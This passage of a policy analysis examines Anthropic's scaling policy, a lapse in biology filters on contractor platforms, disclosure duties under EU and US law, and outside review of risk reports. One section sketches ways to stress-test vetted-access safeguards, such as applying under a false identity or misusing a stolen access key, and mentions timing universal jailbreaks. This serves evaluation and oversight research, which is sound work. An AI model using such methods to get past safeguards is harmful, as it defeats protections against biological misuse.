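But the new wording of Anthropic's threshold leaves out some real dangers. If a team already employs a leading specialist and a model halves the time she needs, the model has helped the team significantly without replacing anyone. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said in its August risk report that its models may significantly help relevant attackers but do not meet the new threshold. Some of them might therefore have crossed the old one. Anthropic released Mythos 5 the month after the change, so it changed the threshold as a model was approaching it.

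Mowshowitz considers substitution a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering nothing else. More broadly, he says the original idea was that a company would agree in advance what to do if a model reached a certain point, and he thinks companies should need a much stronger reason to change the rule when a model is about to reach that point. He wants companies to honour a threshold even when they think a particular case should not count, because a company in a hurry to release will find reasons why it doesn't. He also thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made good decisions about what to release, whatever their documents said.

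The rewording probably had little effect on the filters. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it can no longer be certain its current models would not meaningfully assist sophisticated users. Anthropic has therefore restricted a wide range of biology questions on newer models such as Fable 5. These restrictions are most of what its policy promises for a model above the threshold. The rewording could have a greater effect on security, because if Anthropic had declared the threshold crossed, it would find it harder to explain why its security was still at ASL-3 and not near the SL4 that its policy recommends.

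### Who may change a promise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of carrying out its Responsible Scaling Policy and, with the chief executive, proposes changes to it. The board approves the changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who choose some of the directors. The company must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so the public may learn of a change only once it applies. The board and the Trust must both approve a risk report if a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway.

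Employees can also act as a check on Anthropic. The company lets them report breaches anonymously and says it will not use contracts to stop them raising safety concerns in public. Since July, however, it has only had to show the complete risk report to 200 employees, instead of everyone with regular clearance. The change is meant to protect very sensitive information as Anthropic grows, but it also means fewer people can notice if something is missing.

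Anthropic (2026) also keeps a public log of changes to the policy, in which it reported finishing a round of model evaluations three days late in 2024. A company can report only the problems it knows about, and the filter gap lasted eleven months because nobody at Anthropic had noticed it.

### Who would have had to disclose the contractor gap

The gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms is a useful test of the rules, because it was a serious safeguard failure with no known victim.

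| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Disclosure of the gap | Models used only inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own policy | Voluntary | Yes, in the next risk report | Some, but not selected for biological risk |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | In force | Probably to the regulator, not the public | Mostly not covered |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Not as an incident | Covered |
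| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Probably not as an incident | Probably covered |
| Anthropic's proposal for a US law | Proposal | Not as an incident | Covered if substantially riskier than public models |

The best policy is Anthropic's own, which requires each risk report to describe noteworthy cases in which the company's protections differed from what it had said before. The public learned of the gap in the company's protections in August, four months after the gap ended.

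The gap also seems to have breached an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, which from October 2024 required access controls and monitoring where staff, testers or trusted users had access to models with reduced safeguards. The contractor platforms had weak screening and no logging. The current policy mentions contractors and internal tools with fewer restrictions only in its recommendations for AI that can automate research.

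The reporting requirements are also weak for internal models. A risk report must cover an unreleased model if it poses much greater risks of misbehaving or of automating research, but need not cover one that is more dangerous only in biology. The August report did cover Model 2, an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. The Next Web notes that Model 2 had not been through the full set of tests Anthropic runs before a release.

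### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), these duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now request information, obtain access to a model or order a recall.

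Developers can meet these duties by following a Code of Practice, which is voluntary according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

The risks that every signatory to the Code must assess include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, so a company whose model reaches its highest level must define a new one. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the Code also requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity" to protect model weights against theft and unauthorised access or release, including by insiders. Anthropic's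 ASL-3 standard does not cover many insiders who can access the weights, so the company may need to show the regulator protections beyond ASL-3.

Under the Act, a serious incident is one that has led to harm, such as a death or major damage to property, so a missing filter that nobody is known to have exploited would not qualify. But the Code asks signatories to update their confidential report to the EU's AI Office when they have reason to doubt that a model's risks are still acceptable, such as after a near miss. Eleven months without a filter would probably call for an update.

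The Act covers models that a company puts on the European market and largely leaves out those used only internally. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) finds the Act's wording ambiguous on whether it covers biological AI tools, and argues that the developers of ESM3 and similar tools should have the same duties. Otherwise a chatbot's developer would have to assess biological risks while the developer of a more specialised tool might not.

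### American law

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and overlapped with the last few months of the gap. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, a small sum for a leading AI company. Anthropic says it handles such legal requirements in separate documents, so the duty to comply does not necessarily apply to its Responsible Scaling Policy.

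Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, injury caused by tampering with or theft of model weights, injury caused by loss of control of a model, and some kinds of deception by a model. The contractor gap did not meet this definition. The law also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. That exemption would probably cover Anthropic's February report, which overlooked the platforms.

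SB 53 goes further than the European rules on internal models. Developers must explain in their frameworks how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, and they must regularly send the state a summary of their assessments. These summaries are confidential, so other developers and the public cannot see them.

The RAISE Act, which New York's governor signed in December 2025, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. The version legislators passed that June counted a critical failure of technical or administrative controls as an incident if it clearly showed an increased risk of critical harm. That wording might well have covered the contractor gap, but the governor's amendments brought the law closer to California's, so a developer would probably not have to report a similar gap in New York either.

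Congress had not passed a comparable law by June 2026, when Anthropic proposed one in its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026). The proposal would require developers to publish risk reports every six months, hire an independent evaluator and report critical incidents within 15 days. An agency could seek fines and, under some options, block a release. But the proposed definition of a critical incident closely follows California's, so it would not have required an incident report about Anthropic's own gap. The federal rules that stopped people from using Mythos 5 were export controls, which govern who may receive a technology, not how well its filters work.

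A law could require developers to tell a regulator whenever a safeguard they had publicly described was missing, for more than a set number of users or days, from a model above a threshold for biology capabilities. They would have to report this within a few weeks of finding out. Companies would report more false alarms, but regulators would learn which safeguards fail before anyone exploits the failures. The rule would also give companies a reason not to look for missing safeguards, so the law would also need to require regular checks.

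### Evaluating vetted access

Even where the law requires an assessment, developers have a lot of freedom in how they do it. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from October 2026, finds that companies' methods, baselines and reports are too different to compare. It also finds that evaluations concentrate on the version sold to the public, and that regulators see little of how companies respond to new findings. It makes nine recommendations and gives priority to five:

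- Evaluate the biological risks of trusted access programmes.
- Set up monitoring, escalation and incident reporting after release.
- Report how well safeguards perform and how easily people can defeat them.
- Link each capability threshold to a specific response.
- Report uplift in a standard format.

Vetted access should come first because an approved user effectively has a different product. Testing the public filter does not show what the model will answer for accounts exempt from it. Similarly, according to GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from June 2026, developers should report on safeguards separately for each main way they offer a model, since safeguards may differ between platforms and groups of users. If Anthropic had done this with a complete list of its services, the contractor platforms would have stood out.

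An evaluation of a vetted-access programme would need to test the people and procedures as well as the model. Testers could do this without asking a model to design a weapon. With the developer's consent, they could apply under a false identity, or simulate the theft of an access key by using it from an unfamiliar country to see how soon someone noticed. They could also compare an exempt account's answers with the public version's to see how much more an approved user gets.

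Linking thresholds to specific responses would also make it easier to notice when a company moved a threshold, because readers could see which protection the change postponed. But GovAI's recommendations are not binding, and some depend on new guidance or a revised Code.

Tests that allow comparison between companies may come sooner. SecureBio (2026) announced in February that the AI Office had chosen it to develop evaluations of biological threats, as part of a group that includes GovAI. If the regulator ran the same tests on every company's models, it would depend less on each company's own method.

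### What outside reviewers can see

Outside reviewers can check a company's claims only if it shows them the evidence. For METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed one part of Anthropic's August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have removed any passage of the review or stopped its publication, but it did neither.

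Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR was getting access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions.

In November the new arrangement led to a disagreement about whether Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. The biology section should get the same kind of outside review, because Anthropic's claim that its models do not "functionally substitute" for experts also rests on judgement.

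Apparently nobody has published such a review of the August report's biology section. METR's two reviews covered misalignment and automated research. The nearest equivalent is the outside critique of Anthropic's biology assessment for Mythos 5.1, described earlier. Anthropic now lists SecureBio, which has the right expertise, among its evaluators, but SecureBio's work has not yet led to a public verdict on the biology section.

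Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that can automate AI research, so a model could be extremely dangerous in biology without triggering a review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for a review of any section of a report, but The Next Web reported in August that the Trust had not done so. Mowshowitz says that in the Trust's place he would at least request one next time.

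Reviewers also need to be independent. Anthropic's policy bars reviewers with a financial interest in the company and requires the Trust to approve the ones it chooses. Few organisations understand both AI and biological weapons, though, and SecureBio already works for both Anthropic and the European regulator. In June, Anthropic proposed pooled funding and the random assignment of evaluators to companies. Either would make it harder for a company to pick a lenient reviewer.

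### Publishing evidence without helping attackers

A detailed account of biological risk could show an attacker which model to use, which questions it answers well and where its filters are weakest. If a company leaves all this out, readers have to trust its judgment. Anthropic has proposed a standard for public reports that is a sensible compromise. Readers should be able to follow most of the reasoning and reach a conclusion about the risk similar to that of someone who had seen all the information.

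The reason for a redaction matters as much as its length. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other AI developers. That is a commercial reason and perhaps also a safety one, but it has little to do with weapons. METR was allowed to say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. A similar rule would suit biology, where readers cannot tell whether a redacted passage contains instructions for making a weapon, a trade secret or something embarrassing to the company. Since July, Anthropic's policy has required it to disclose each redaction in the public version of a risk report and to try to give a brief reason.

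Companies can sometimes describe confidential information in general terms instead of removing it. Anthropic let a copy of Mythos 5 read internal documents and criticise a draft of the August report's misalignment section. The model wrote that Anthropic had completely removed an important incident that could have been described in abstract terms, and Anthropic called the model's criticisms fair. A developer's own model is hardly an independent reviewer, but a human expert with the same access could make similar suggestions about biology.

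Companies can publish much useful evidence that gives attackers little help. A company can report how many people took part in an uplift trial and how much AI access improved their results, without publishing the plans they wrote. It can also report how many hours testers needed to find a universal jailbreak without describing the jailbreak. Publishing detailed comparisons of services is riskier, because a table of the safeguards for each group of users would show an attacker which group to join. The company should give the full comparison to the regulator and outside reviewers, but could tell the public only whether each service met the required standard.

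Developers can also make public disclosure of a security failure safer by waiting until they have fixed it. If Anthropic had announced in March that its contractors had no biology filters, an attacker could have applied for a job with one of its vendors. By August the filters were on, and the company could safely publish the cause, the number of people involved and the length of the gap. A developer could tell a regulator about such a failure immediately and tell the public after fixing it, with a deadline for public disclosure even if the repair is unfinished.
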